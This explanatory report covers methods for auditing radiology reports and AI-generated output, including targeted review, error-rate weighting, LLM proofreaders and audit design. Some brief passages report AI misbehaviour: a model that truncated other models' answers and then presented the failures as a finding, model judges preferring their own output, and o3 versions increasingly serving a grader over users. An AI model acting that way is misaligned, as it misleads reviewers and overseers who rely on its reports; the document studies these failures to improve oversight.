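Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) point out in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* that the image program is needed because a report can omit a finding without contradicting itself. They also stress that a mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong, since the image program may have mistaken a normal structure for disease or the text program may have misread the report.

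Ridley's *AI speeds up peer review by flagging potential missed reads* describes a test of software for choosing reports to review, run by a team led by Sarah Thomas at Duke University. The team used a month of CT scans of the lung arteries from Virtual Radiologic, a company that reads scans remotely. Doctors usually order these scans to look for blood clots, but the images also show part of the liver. The software screened 2,573 examinations for suspicious liver lesions more than 1 cm across and found 136 in which the images seemed to show a lesion but the report mentioned none. Two abdominal radiologists reviewed the 136 separately, with a third to settle disagreements, and confirmed 13 missed lesions, or 0.5% of all the examinations. The reviewers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91.

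The radiologists therefore looked at 5% of the examinations, or about 10 for each missed lesion. A random sample of 136 would have contained fewer than one of the 13 on average. The Duke team estimate that without the software, reviewers would have had to read at least 66 examinations per missed lesion. Reading all 2,573 to find the same 13 would mean 198 each, so the figure of 66 would be right if there were 39 missed lesions in total, three times as many as the software found. The study also can't say how many hours the software saved, because the readers did not time themselves, according to Health Imaging's *Might AI automation improve peer review?*

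### Missed bleeds and blood clots

Other groups have used the same method to look for bleeding inside the skull and for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries. For *Utility of Artificial Intelligence Tool as a Prospective Radiology Peer Reviewer*, Rao, Zohrabian and colleagues (2019) ran software on head CTs that radiologists had reported as free of bleeding. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar audit at a trauma centre in Melbourne. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* covers clots that happened to be visible on heart scans.

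Two further studies differ more in design. The hospitals in *Cross-Check QA* (2023) used software to check urgent CTs for bleeding, clots and neck fractures, but flagged a case only if the software was highly confident and the radiologist had not opened its result. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, screened chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals for seven kinds of abnormality, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs.

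| Study | Examinations screened | Flagged | Confirmed misses | Share of flags confirmed | Misses per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke liver study | 2,573 | 136 | 13 | 10% | 5.1 |
| Rao and colleagues | 5,585 | 28 | 16 | 57% | 2.9 |
| Zia and colleagues | 2,916 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 1.4 |
| *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* | 1,534 | 17 | 10 | 59% | 6.5 |
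| *Cross-Check QA* | 111,674 | 46 | 26 | 57% | 0.2 |
| Topff and colleagues | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 0.7% | 1.4 |

The share of flags that reviewers confirm is a poor guide to how common errors are. Reviewers confirmed 57% of flags in both the study by Rao and colleagues and *Cross-Check QA*, but the rate of confirmed misses was about 12 times as high in the Rao study. The share depends on the software's confidence threshold for flagging a case and on which cases it is allowed to flag.

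The count of misses also depends on what the researchers include. Zia and colleagues report two true misses in Melbourne, or about 1 in 1,400 scans. Their reviewer found four bleeds that should have been reported and weren't, but they left out two because later scans showed that the blood had cleared. That is a reasonable way to count harm, but it halves the count of errors, and their projection of 13 to 14 missed bleeds a year should be about 27.

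The miss rate also depends on the denominator. Rao and colleagues report that radiologists missed 1.6% of all known bleeds, but the 16 misses are only 0.3% of the reports the radiologists had marked clear. The gap is wider for clots on scans done for other reasons. In *Missed Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Wildman-Tobriner, Ngo and colleagues (2021) found 49 missed clots in 11,913 CTs, or 0.4%. The original radiologists had reported 79 others, so they had missed 38% of all the clots found.

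The Dutch software flagged 5,289 X-rays, about a fifth of the total. A radiologist employed by the software's maker reviewed them all in under five hours, at around 3 seconds each, without access to the patients' earlier scans. The hospitals' own radiologists then checked the 47 X-rays this reviewer had picked out and confirmed 35 misses, or one for every 151 flagged X-rays. Nobody checked the 5,242 that the reviewer had dismissed, so some real misses may be among them.

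### What the software also misses

Screening software can find only the abnormalities it was built to detect. The Duke liver software could not have detected a missed lung tumour in the same scan. Topff and colleagues add that their system would miss a report that mentions a nodule but wrongly calls it harmless, because it would find a nodule in both the image and the text. It also couldn't process bedside X-rays, which are often of sicker patients.

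The software misses some cases even of the abnormality it is designed to detect. Zia and colleagues had a neuroradiologist re-read 1,446 head CTs, including those the software had not flagged, and found that it had missed 30 of 210 bleeds. It detected 90% of bleeds in inpatients but only 7 of 13 in outpatients, perhaps because outpatients' bleeds were older and fainter. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* reports a sensitivity of 50% for its lung nodule software.

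Most studies can't measure how often radiologists and software miss the same finding, because reviewers see only the cases in which the two disagree. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* covers 3,316 patients with suspected pulmonary embolism. Readers re-examined the 95 disagreements and concluded that the radiologists had missed 60 clots and the software 23. Nobody re-read the scans of the 2,588 patients whom both had cleared. The study's sensitivities, 91.6% for the radiologists and 96.8% for the software, are probably too high because they leave out any clots that both missed.

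The number of lesions that both the software and the radiologists missed can be roughly estimated in the same way that ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. In a follow-up to the liver study, Thomas, Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying radiologically significant incidental breast lesions on chest CT*, confirmed 76 breast lesions in 3,541 examinations. The software had found 69 and the original radiologists 30, so 23 were found by both. The radiologists had therefore found a third of the lesions that the software found. If they also found a third of the lesions that the software missed, then it missed 21 in total, made up of the 7 that only the radiologists found and 14 that nobody found.

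The estimate of 14 is probably too low because it assumes that a lesion the software misses is no harder than usual for a radiologist to see. Small or faint lesions are likely to be hard for both. The lesions that the original radiologists missed averaged 1.4 cm wide, compared with 3.0 cm for those they found.

Comparing radiologists' reports with software output can reveal errors because the two often fail on different scans. Of 267 confirmed bleeds in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, the radiologists missed 29 that the software caught, and the software missed 33 that the radiologists caught. A practice can therefore learn a lot from the disagreements, but agreement doesn't prove that a report is right.

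### Language models that proofread reports

Large language models can check the wording of a report for mistakes, such as a fracture described as on the left in one paragraph and on the right in the next. Without the images they can't detect a tumour the radiologist missed, but they can check every report at little expense.

The main problem with language-model proofreaders in routine use is false flags. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tested three versions of a proofreader on 1,000 real reports. The simplest version read each report once and flagged 192, of which only 6.3% contained a real error. In the best version, a small model removed headers and other irrelevant text, a larger one listed possible errors, and a further step rechecked each one. This version flagged 88 reports, of which 15.9% contained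 a real error. The number of real errors found stayed about the same, at 12 to 14. Reviewers looked only at flagged reports, so the number of errors missed by every version is unknown.

The share of flags that are correct is hard to compare between studies because they define errors differently. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 56.5% of the model's flags were correct, and it found 117 errors in 800 Chinese emergency reports. That is about ten times as many errors per report as Kim and colleagues found. Shen and colleagues also counted spelling, punctuation and date mistakes, which are probably much more common than the factual errors Kim and colleagues counted.

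Results on planted errors need similar care. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on PET/CT reports. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of correct reports, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on wrong and on correct reports) was 94.4%, compared with 84.0% for the best general-purpose language model they tried. But if 1% of real reports contained errors like the planted ones, even the small model's flags would be right only about one time in seven.

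Performance also varies by type of error. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of error in 256 reports. GPT-4.1 caught 85% of inappropriate recommendations in X-ray reports but only 34% of physically impossible findings in MRI reports. Both models are now old, and the researchers used them without special training or prompting. Newer models may well do better, but a practice would still need to measure sensitivity separately for each kind of error it wants to catch.

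Language models may be most useful in an image screen for reading the reports. In the heart scan study, the text program missed two clots that the radiologists had reported. Cheng and colleagues tested a small language model and a set of keyword rules on whether each report matched the scores from an image program, using the same reports and scores for both. The language model was right for 98.5% of pairs and the rules for 80.5%. Most of the difference came from reports that affirmed a finding or expressed doubt about it. The test measured only whether the report matched the scores, not whether it was right about the patient.

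### Estimating the overall rate from a targeted sample

A practice that targets its reviews can still estimate its overall error rate, provided it knows how likely each report was to be selected. Each error then counts as one divided by that chance:

estimated errors = sum of 1 / (chance of selection), over all reviewed reports found to be wrong.

If the practice reviews one in 19 of some group of reports, it counts each error it finds there as 19 errors. On average this gives the right total, because each wrong report has a 1 in 19 chance of adding 19 to the count and otherwise adds nothing. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

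Suppose software flags 500 of 10,000 reports, and the practice reviews all 500 along with 500 chosen at random from the other 9,500.

| | Reports | Reviewed | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 500 | 5 | 19 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 55 | | 145 |

The estimated error rate is 1.45% overall and 10% among flagged reports. Dividing all 55 errors by the 1,000 reviews would give 5.5%, nearly four times the estimated overall rate. With the weights applied, about two thirds of the errors are in reports that the software passed.

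The estimate's 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.8% to 2.7%, because most of the estimate rests on five errors. A simple random sample of 1,000 would give a slightly narrower interval but would contain only about 15 errors instead of 55. In this example, targeting finds many more errors but does not improve the estimate of how common they are.

Weighting corrects for how the practice chose the reports, but it can magnify reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly flagged 1% of the correct reports in the random group, they would add about five false errors, each with a weight of 19, and the estimated total would rise from 145 to about 240. The practice would need to correct for reviewer sensitivity and false flags within each group before adding the groups together.

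The method also depends on the unflagged sample being random. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* covers 5,042 CT scans, but reviewers checked only 2.2% of the negative cases. If they chose those cases at random, each missed clot they found would represent about 45 among all the negative cases. The paper calculates that 99.9% of the software's negative results across the cohort could be right. A sample of about 110 scans is too small to establish that, because even if it contained no missed clots, up to 2.7% of the negative results could still be wrong.

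### Why every group needs some random review

Weighting can't provide information about reports that had no chance of selection. If a practice reviews only flagged reports, it learns nothing about the rest, however many it reviews. Cases that colleagues submit can't go into the estimate either, since nobody knows how likely they were to be submitted.

A risk model without random review can also reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose a practice updates Sheu's priorities only from the reviews the model recommends. A radiologist with a few early errors in chest CT will get more chest CT reviews, which will find more errors. If the same radiologist starts to misread spine MRIs, the model will keep giving those scans a low priority because nobody is checking them. Sheu's team avoided this because every preliminary report had a final report to compare it with, but most practices have no second reading.

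Reviewing each radiologist mainly in their weakest category also distorts comparisons between radiologists. Everyone's recorded rate will be too high, and a radiologist with one bad category may look worse than one who is mediocre in all of them. Sampling randomly from each person's full workload, or weighting the results properly, makes the comparison fairer.

Reviewers should also not know which cases the software flagged, or they may examine those more closely and approve the rest with little scrutiny. The organisers of the Drogheda and Navan look-back took a similar precaution.

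Small groups need a minimum number of random reviews, because a sample from the whole practice will include few of their scans. In Melbourne, about 7% of the re-read head CTs came from outpatients, the group in which the software missed almost half of the bleeds. A random sample of 200 scans would include about 13 from outpatients, perhaps two of them with bleeds. If the practice had 10,000 scans, 700 of them from outpatients, it could instead review 100 from outpatients and 100 from everyone else. Each error found in an outpatient's report would then count as 7 errors, and each error found in any other report as 93. The overall estimate would be less precise, but the practice would have a much better chance of noticing that the software was failing in outpatients.

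## What is known about checking AI output the same way

Radiologists have begun to review reports that AI drafted or wrote, using much the same methods they use to review each other's reports. In most of the clinical studies, a radiologist corrected the AI's draft before anyone reviewed it. The scores therefore reflect the combined work of the radiologist and the AI, and a good score may be due more to the corrections than to the draft.

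### AI drafts at Northwestern

The closest match to ordinary peer review comes from Northwestern, a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a model that drafts a report on any plain X-ray within seconds. The radiologist then checks, edits and signs the draft. Radiologists took an average of 160 seconds per report with the drafts, compared with 189 before. They still made about 31 word changes per 100 words in the median chest draft, and 63 in the median draft for other body parts.

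Reviewers then scored 800 finished reports, 400 on chest X-rays and 400 on other body parts. Half of each set dated from before the radiologists began using the model. Four radiologists scored the chest reports and four scored the rest, and none scored their own. They were told to interpret the images before grading each report from 1 to 4, and they didn't know who had written it or whether AI had helped. A 4 meant that every finding was right, a 3 meant a problem with a non-critical finding, and a 2 meant a problem with a critical finding, one that would change the patient's immediate care. Scores for reports written with and without AI did not differ significantly (P = 0.41).

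The paper's text gives no discrepancy rate, but a minimum can be calculated from its agreement figures. The reviewers were unanimous on 61.4% of reports, so at least one reviewer scored each of the other 38.6% below 4. Each report had at most four reviewers, so at least roughly 10% of all scores were below 4, more than three times RADPEER's 2.9%. Reviewers who read the images before judging the report, and who mark it down for non-critical findings, will object more often than someone who looks only briefly at an old scan.

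The study was large enough to detect a modest change in the scores, since Huang and colleagues calculate in their supplement that they needed 351 reports for 80% power to detect a small effect. It was much less able to detect a change in the rate of serious errors. Suppose 0.4% of ordinary reports contain a significant discrepancy, as in RADPEER, and each report gets a single yes-or-no verdict. With 400 reports in each group, AI drafts would have to raise that rate to about 3% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The result is good evidence that the drafts did not make reports much worse in general, but they could have doubled the rate of serious errors without the study detecting it.

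Addenda don't settle the question either. Radiologists added corrections to 16 of 11,980 reports before the change and 17 of 11,980 afterwards. Counts this small are consistent with anything from a halving to a doubling of the true rate, and they include only errors that somebody noticed.

Huang and colleagues also did not assign the drafts at random. They compared radiologists with their own earlier work, and radiologists could choose whether to open the template containing the draft. If radiologists used it more for simple cases, the AI-assisted reports would look better than they should.

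The blinding may also have been imperfect. The reports were not labelled as AI-assisted, but some reviewers may have recognised the model's uniform format. Reviewers gave AI-assisted chest reports significantly higher marks for text quality.

A separate test used AI drafts that no radiologist had edited. For 11 weeks, software searched the drafts for 97,651 X-rays for an unexpected pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. It flagged 78 X-rays, and the radiologists' reports confirmed 56 of them. Radiologists had contacted the treating doctors about 33 pneumothoraces that met the study's criteria, and the software had flagged 24 of those (73%). With only 33 cases, that rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The test also couldn't count any pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the AI missed. The text-writing part of the model had only 125 million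 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so newer models may do much better.

In a South Korean study of a different model, five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays. AI drafts again sped up reading, by an average of 14 seconds per image, and raised the radiologists' sensitivity for certain findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*.

### RADPEER scores for AI reports

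*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a more closely matched comparison, in which two junior radiologists separately reported each patient's chest X-ray, one starting from an AI draft and the other working alone. On a scale based on RADPEER, the AI-assisted reports averaged 4.30 for agreement and the unassisted reports 4.14. Easier cases can't explain this difference, because both radiologists reported the same images. The AI-assisted scores also varied less, perhaps because the drafts prevented some of the worst reports.

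Those averages can't be compared with RADPEER's usual figures. On the ACR's current scale, 1 means agreement and 3 is the worst score, but in this paper a higher score is better. An earlier version, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), defines category 1 as a clinically significant discrepancy. Two hospitals could therefore both report "RADPEER scores" for their AI but use 1 to mean nearly opposite things.

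*From Bench to Bedside* also gives the pilot data behind the study's size. In 30 cases, the average difference between the two groups' scores was 0.207 points, with a standard deviation of 0.872. The usual formula for 80% power gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.872 / 0.207)² ≈ 139 patients.

About 140 patients are enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a point in an average score, but it takes about 2,000 reviews to distinguish a significant discrepancy rate of 0.8% from one of 0.4%. Studies of AI reports can therefore easily be large enough to show that the average report improved, but far too small to show whether dangerous reports, which are rare, became more common.

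RADPEER separates understandable misses from other misses, which helps in judging a colleague but fits AI poorly, because someone who relies on software mainly needs to know whether its report is safe to use. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) therefore pairs RADPEER with a scale of clinical acceptability for AI-written emergency reports. A report gets the lowest grade if it has major factual errors, such as a missed finding or the wrong side of the body, that make it unusable even after editing.

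The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of a Google medical model in which a radiologist compares the AI's report with the original and judges whether each would lead to correct treatment. The radiologist's options include rating either report as better or finding that both would lead to the wrong treatment. The AI can therefore be rated right when it disagrees with the original, though the rating is still one expert's opinion.

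### Monitoring imaging AI in use

These studies each cover a limited period, but a hospital may run the same software for years while its scanners and patients change. By December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,016 AI algorithms, more than three quarters of them for radiology, according to Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms*. Around the same time, the American College of Radiology launched Assess-AI, a registry that collects algorithms' results, patient demographics, examination details and information from the radiologist's report.

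The registry tracks how often the algorithm and the report agree, and compares each site with national benchmarks and similar facilities. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI* page, it also records the imaging equipment, scanning protocol and software version. If agreement falls in the week after a software update, the site can check the update first.

Uptake was slow at first. Four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were signing up, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* reports that in 2026 the ACR published the registry's technical framework and approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, a guidance document that covers monitoring.

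Automatic comparison lets a site spot a change quickly. If an algorithm normally disagrees with 5% of reports and the rate rises to 7%, the site needs about 800 examinations for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, by the formula used earlier for comparing readers. For a common type of scan, collecting that many may take only a few weeks, and no specialist has to re-read anything.

But the registry measures discrepancies, not errors, so agreement can improve when radiologists repeat the algorithm's mistakes. In an invented example, an algorithm misses 20 of 200 brain bleeds. Radiologists who read the scans without seeing its results catch 18 of the 20, and the registry records 18 disagreements. If they see the algorithm's negative result first and some of them trust it, they might catch only 12. The registry would then show better agreement, although six more bleeds would go unreported. The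 hospitals in *Cross-Check QA* avoided this problem by flagging only cases in which the radiologist had not opened the software's result.

### People and models as judges

An algorithm's yes-or-no answer is fairly simple to compare with a report. When AI writes the whole report, somebody has to judge the text, and radiologists don't agree much more about AI reports than about each other's.

In *RadRef* (2026), two board-certified radiologists independently marked false findings and omissions in 200 chest X-ray reports, one by a radiologist and one by AI for each of 100 studies. The two reviewers' agreement on omissions, measured by Kendall's tau-b, was 0.386 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.55). Tau-b compares how two judges rank the same cases, with 0 for no association and 1 for identical rankings. If there were no ties, 0.386 would mean that the reviewers put about 69% of pairs of cases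 in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

RadRef is software that scores a report without a reference report to compare it with. Its agreement with the radiologists on omissions was 0.295, not far below their agreement with each other. The gap is small partly because the radiologists agreed so little. The software agreed with the radiologists about which of the two reports was better for 63% of the studies in one configuration and 68.5% in another.

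In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures for a more structured task. Their language-model judge matches findings in an AI report with those in a reference report and counts any unmatched findings as errors. Radiologists who audited its decisions on 60 studies confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted.

About one in 16 of the counted errors was therefore a false flag. Wrong matches are rarer but can hide real errors. If each report has 20 matched findings and each match has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, about a quarter of reports will contain at least one wrong match. The radiologists were also checking decisions the judge had already made, which tends to produce more agreement than judging the findings from scratch. The judge also treats the reference report as correct, so if the AI reports a real finding that the original radiologist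 missed, the judge will count it as an AI error.

The same paper shows that a simple count of errors can be misleading. Most of the CT models that Corbière and colleagues tested made a greater number of significant errors than a fixed template that reports every scan as normal. Suppose a set of scans contains 100 significant findings. The template misses all of them and so makes 100 errors. A model that correctly reports 40, misses 60 and adds 55 false ones makes 115 errors. The template makes fewer errors, but it would never detect any disease. Auditors need to count missed and false findings separately and decide how much each matters.

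Using more judges can even out differences in how strict they are. The 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge, run by Mass General Brigham and the ACR, collected 2,840 evaluations of 117 cases from 113 participants, an average of about 24 per case. These figures come from the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), published by Harrison.ai, whose model took part. But extra opinions on the same cases do little to reveal rare failures. If none of the 117 cases showed a particular failure, its true rate could still be as high as 2.6%.

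### Grading professional work by hand

Outside medicine, the research group Epoch AI has graded models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and research planning. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every output from those two models had an employee submitted it. Their failure rate would therefore be 35% if reviewers scored each requirement, but 100% if they judged only whether each output was acceptable.

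In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the write-up might have missed the mistake, because the evidence for it was in the experiment's settings.

Epoch also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. That is sensible for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it means the average score understates how well the models do across all of Epoch's work.

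*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round that November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. An auditor who relied on the benchmarks would have expected work of similar quality from both.

The models were also poor judges of this work, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues that found the same bias, known as self-preference, across 20 models. More capable models were not less biased, and some were more biased. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own output may be better, so a fair test needs an independent measure of quality. Epoch's hand grading provides one, though for only a few tasks.

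*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of AI-written research papers, also concludes that its automated reviewer can't be trusted on its own. A second kind of review, which covered the material behind each paper as well as the text, found three ways the research failed.

### How AI output differs from a colleague's report

Some differences between auditing radiologists and auditing AI have been measured, but others are inferences from how the systems work.

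| | Radiologists' reports | AI output | Basis for the AI column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the task | Takes specialist time, and readers may remember the case | Cheap, with no memory of the first attempt | Inference from how models work |
| Blind review | Difficult within one department | Practical, though style may give the author away | Done at Northwestern with edited drafts |
| Planted errors | Take effort to prepare and hide | Cheap to produce in large numbers | Tested mainly on old reports, not in live use |
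| Reaction to bad scores | Possible retaliation, probably small | None from the model, but its vendor may object | Inference |
| Repeated faults | Mostly limited to one reader's work | The same fault can appear wherever the model runs | Inference |
| Change over time | Usually gradual | Abrupt when the version changes | Seen in Epoch's two rounds |
| Bias in the reviewer | Leniency towards colleagues | Self-preference in model judges | Measured, but not in radiology audits |

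Auditors can easily rerun a model on the same inputs, which is an advantage, but comparing the answers reveals only some kinds of error. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that the answers are correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 5% of the time across 1,000 inputs. If the errors come from 100 inputs that it gets wrong half the time, running everything twice will produce conflicting answers on about 50 of them. If they come from 50 inputs that it gets wrong every time, the two runs will agree on all 50, and the auditor will find none of the errors.

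Planted errors have a similar limit. They let auditors measure how often a reviewer catches a particular kind of mistake, but the mistakes auditors think of may be easier to spot than those a model makes by itself. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes the related point that a language model's success at detecting errors inserted into radiology reports is not evidence that live reports will contain fewer errors.

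Rare faults matter more at scale. A radiologist who writes 20,000 reports a year and makes a certain mistake in 1 of every 10,000 will make it about twice a year. A model that makes the same mistake at the same rate will make it about 1,000 times in 10 million reports. But once an auditor has found the fault, the developer may be able to correct it everywhere at once, whereas each radiologist has to learn separately.

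An audit's results go out of date quickly when new versions are released. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65% in Epoch's October round, and less than a month later Fable 5.2 scored 82%. Even if the two rounds aren't exactly comparable, the October score was soon a poor guide to the model people were using. Splitting a sample between versions also makes each estimate less precise. If the same number of reviews is divided equally among four versions, the margin of error for each is twice as wide.

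Radiologists share blind spots, but two copies of a model, or two models trained on similar data, could share many more. This may be the most serious difference between radiology peer review and having one model check another. The self-preference studies don't measure it directly, because a model judging output can favour its own style without missing the same errors.

Training can add to the problem. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader wanted something different from what its users or developers wanted. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

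Recorded error rates can become misleading even without that tendency, if a developer fixes only the errors the judge finds. Suppose 4% of a model's outputs are wrong. Half of these errors are slips, and the judge catches 80% of them. The other half come from a misunderstanding the judge shares, and it catches only 10% of those. The judge therefore records an error rate of 1.8%. If the developer then trains away every kind of error the judge caught, the true error rate falls by a little under half, from 4% to 2.2%. But if the judge still catches 80% of the remaining slips and 10% of the remaining errors from the misunderstanding, the recorded rate falls by almost three quarters, from 1.8% to 0.5%.

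## A worked design for auditing high-volume AI output

In this invented example, a company's AI turns recordings of medical appointments into 1,000,000 written notes a month. Serious errors appear in 5,000 of the notes (0.5%), but the auditors don't know this. They can afford to have clinicians check 5,000 notes a month against the recordings. Only the findings credited to a named study, hospital or laboratory are real.

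### Deciding what counts and what the audit is for

The auditors first need a definition of a serious error that reviewers can apply consistently. Radiologists agreed poorly when they graded how forgivable a miss was. They agreed much better when they judged only whether a difference would change treatment, though those cases were easier. The auditors therefore ask one yes-or-no question: could a clinician who relied on this note alone give the wrong treatment, or fail to give one the patient needs?

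Reviewers who answer yes also pick a type of error, such as a wrong dose or an omitted allergy. The list includes "other" because a fault that fits none of the named types could disappear without it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's built-in AI judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 test conversations, the judge commented on 114 faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation and filed 113 of them under brand voice.

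The audit aims to estimate the overall rate of serious errors and to find as many errors as possible so that the company can fix their causes. Estimating the rate requires a random sample, which contains few errors to learn from, so the auditors have to divide their reviews between the two aims. A random sample of 5,000 notes would probably miss a fault that affects one note in 100,000, so the auditors don't rely on sampling to catch faults that rare.

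### Splitting the reviews between flagged and unflagged notes

A simple random sample of 5,000 notes would contain about 25 serious errors. The standard error, the typical chance difference between the estimated rate and the true rate, would be 0.10 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the auditors would typically report a rate of 0.5%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points.

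Suppose a screen flags 2% of the notes, and these contain 60% of the errors. The 20,000 flagged notes then include 3,000 errors, a rate of 15%. The other 980,000 notes include 2,000 errors, a rate of about 0.2%. If clinicians review 2,000 flagged notes and 3,000 unflagged ones, the sample will contain about 306 errors, 12 times as many as before. But the standard error of the estimated overall error rate falls only from 0.10 to 0.08 percentage points.

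Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the formula that explains this. Leaving out a small adjustment for the size of each group, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

variance = sum over the groups of *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*,

where *W* is the group's share of all notes, *p* its error rate and *n* the number of reviews.

| Group | Share of notes | Error rate | Reviews | Errors in sample | Variance (squared percentage points) |
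|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2% | 15% | 2,000 | 300 | 0.0003 |
| Unflagged | 98% | 0.2% | 3,000 | 6 | 0.0065 |
| Total | 100% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 306 | 0.0068 |

The unflagged group produces 96% of the variance. With selection weights, each error in the flagged sample stands for 10 errors, while each one in the unflagged sample stands for about 327. The auditors would estimate a total of about 4,300 errors if the unflagged sample contained four, and about 5,600 if it contained eight. The 300 errors in the flagged sample don't reduce that uncertainty.

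Other ways of dividing the reviews favour one aim or the other.

| Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Errors in sample | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,900 | 25 | 0.095 |
| 700 | 4,300 | 114 | 0.073 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 306 | 0.082 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 602 | 0.140 |

The second row is close to Neyman allocation, the best division for estimating the rate, which gives more reviews to groups that are large or whose results vary a lot. The last row finds the most errors, but its estimate is less precise than a simple random sample's. The auditors choose 2,000 and 3,000 because they want plenty of errors to study and can accept a slightly less precise estimate of the rate.

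They should be cautious about moving much further from the groups' natural proportions. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested ways of choosing AI outputs for human grading. The researchers recommend starting with proportional sampling, as in the first row, because unequal sampling can backfire when the automatic scores show high confidence but people's verdicts vary. But in this example, proportional sampling would find too few errors to help with fixing them.

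Leaving out the unflagged notes would be worse. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, the automatic check meant to block failures flagged none, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction formula can recover the true rate from a check that never flags anything.

### Hiding the source and assigning the notes

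Software puts all 5,000 notes into one queue in random order. It hides from each reviewer whether the screen flagged a note, which version of the AI wrote it and what any other reviewer thought of it.

A suggestion can strongly influence an expert's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

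Reading the AI's note first can influence a reviewer's judgment, and radiologists seem to find more discrepancies when they can't see the first report. Reviewers therefore listen to the recording and write down the diagnosis, drugs and follow-up plan before they open the note. This makes each review slower but should reveal more omissions.

A mixed queue may also keep reviewers more alert. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher share of those cancers than they did when they read the same 100 cases in one session. About one in 16 notes in the mixed queue would contain a serious error, compared with only about one in 490 in a queue of unflagged notes.

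Reviewers can't choose their notes, and the software reassigns any note left unscored for two days. Even a much smaller loss than the Alberta pilot's 24% could matter, because the unflagged sample contains only about six errors. If reviewers skipped two of the notes with those errors, the estimated total would fall by about 650, or 13%.

### Planting known errors

To measure reviewer sensitivity, the auditors add 100 notes with known serious errors to the queue each month, on top of the 5,000. Reviewers know that planted errors exist but not where they are. If they catch 60 of the 100, their estimated sensitivity is 60%, plus or minus about 10 points.

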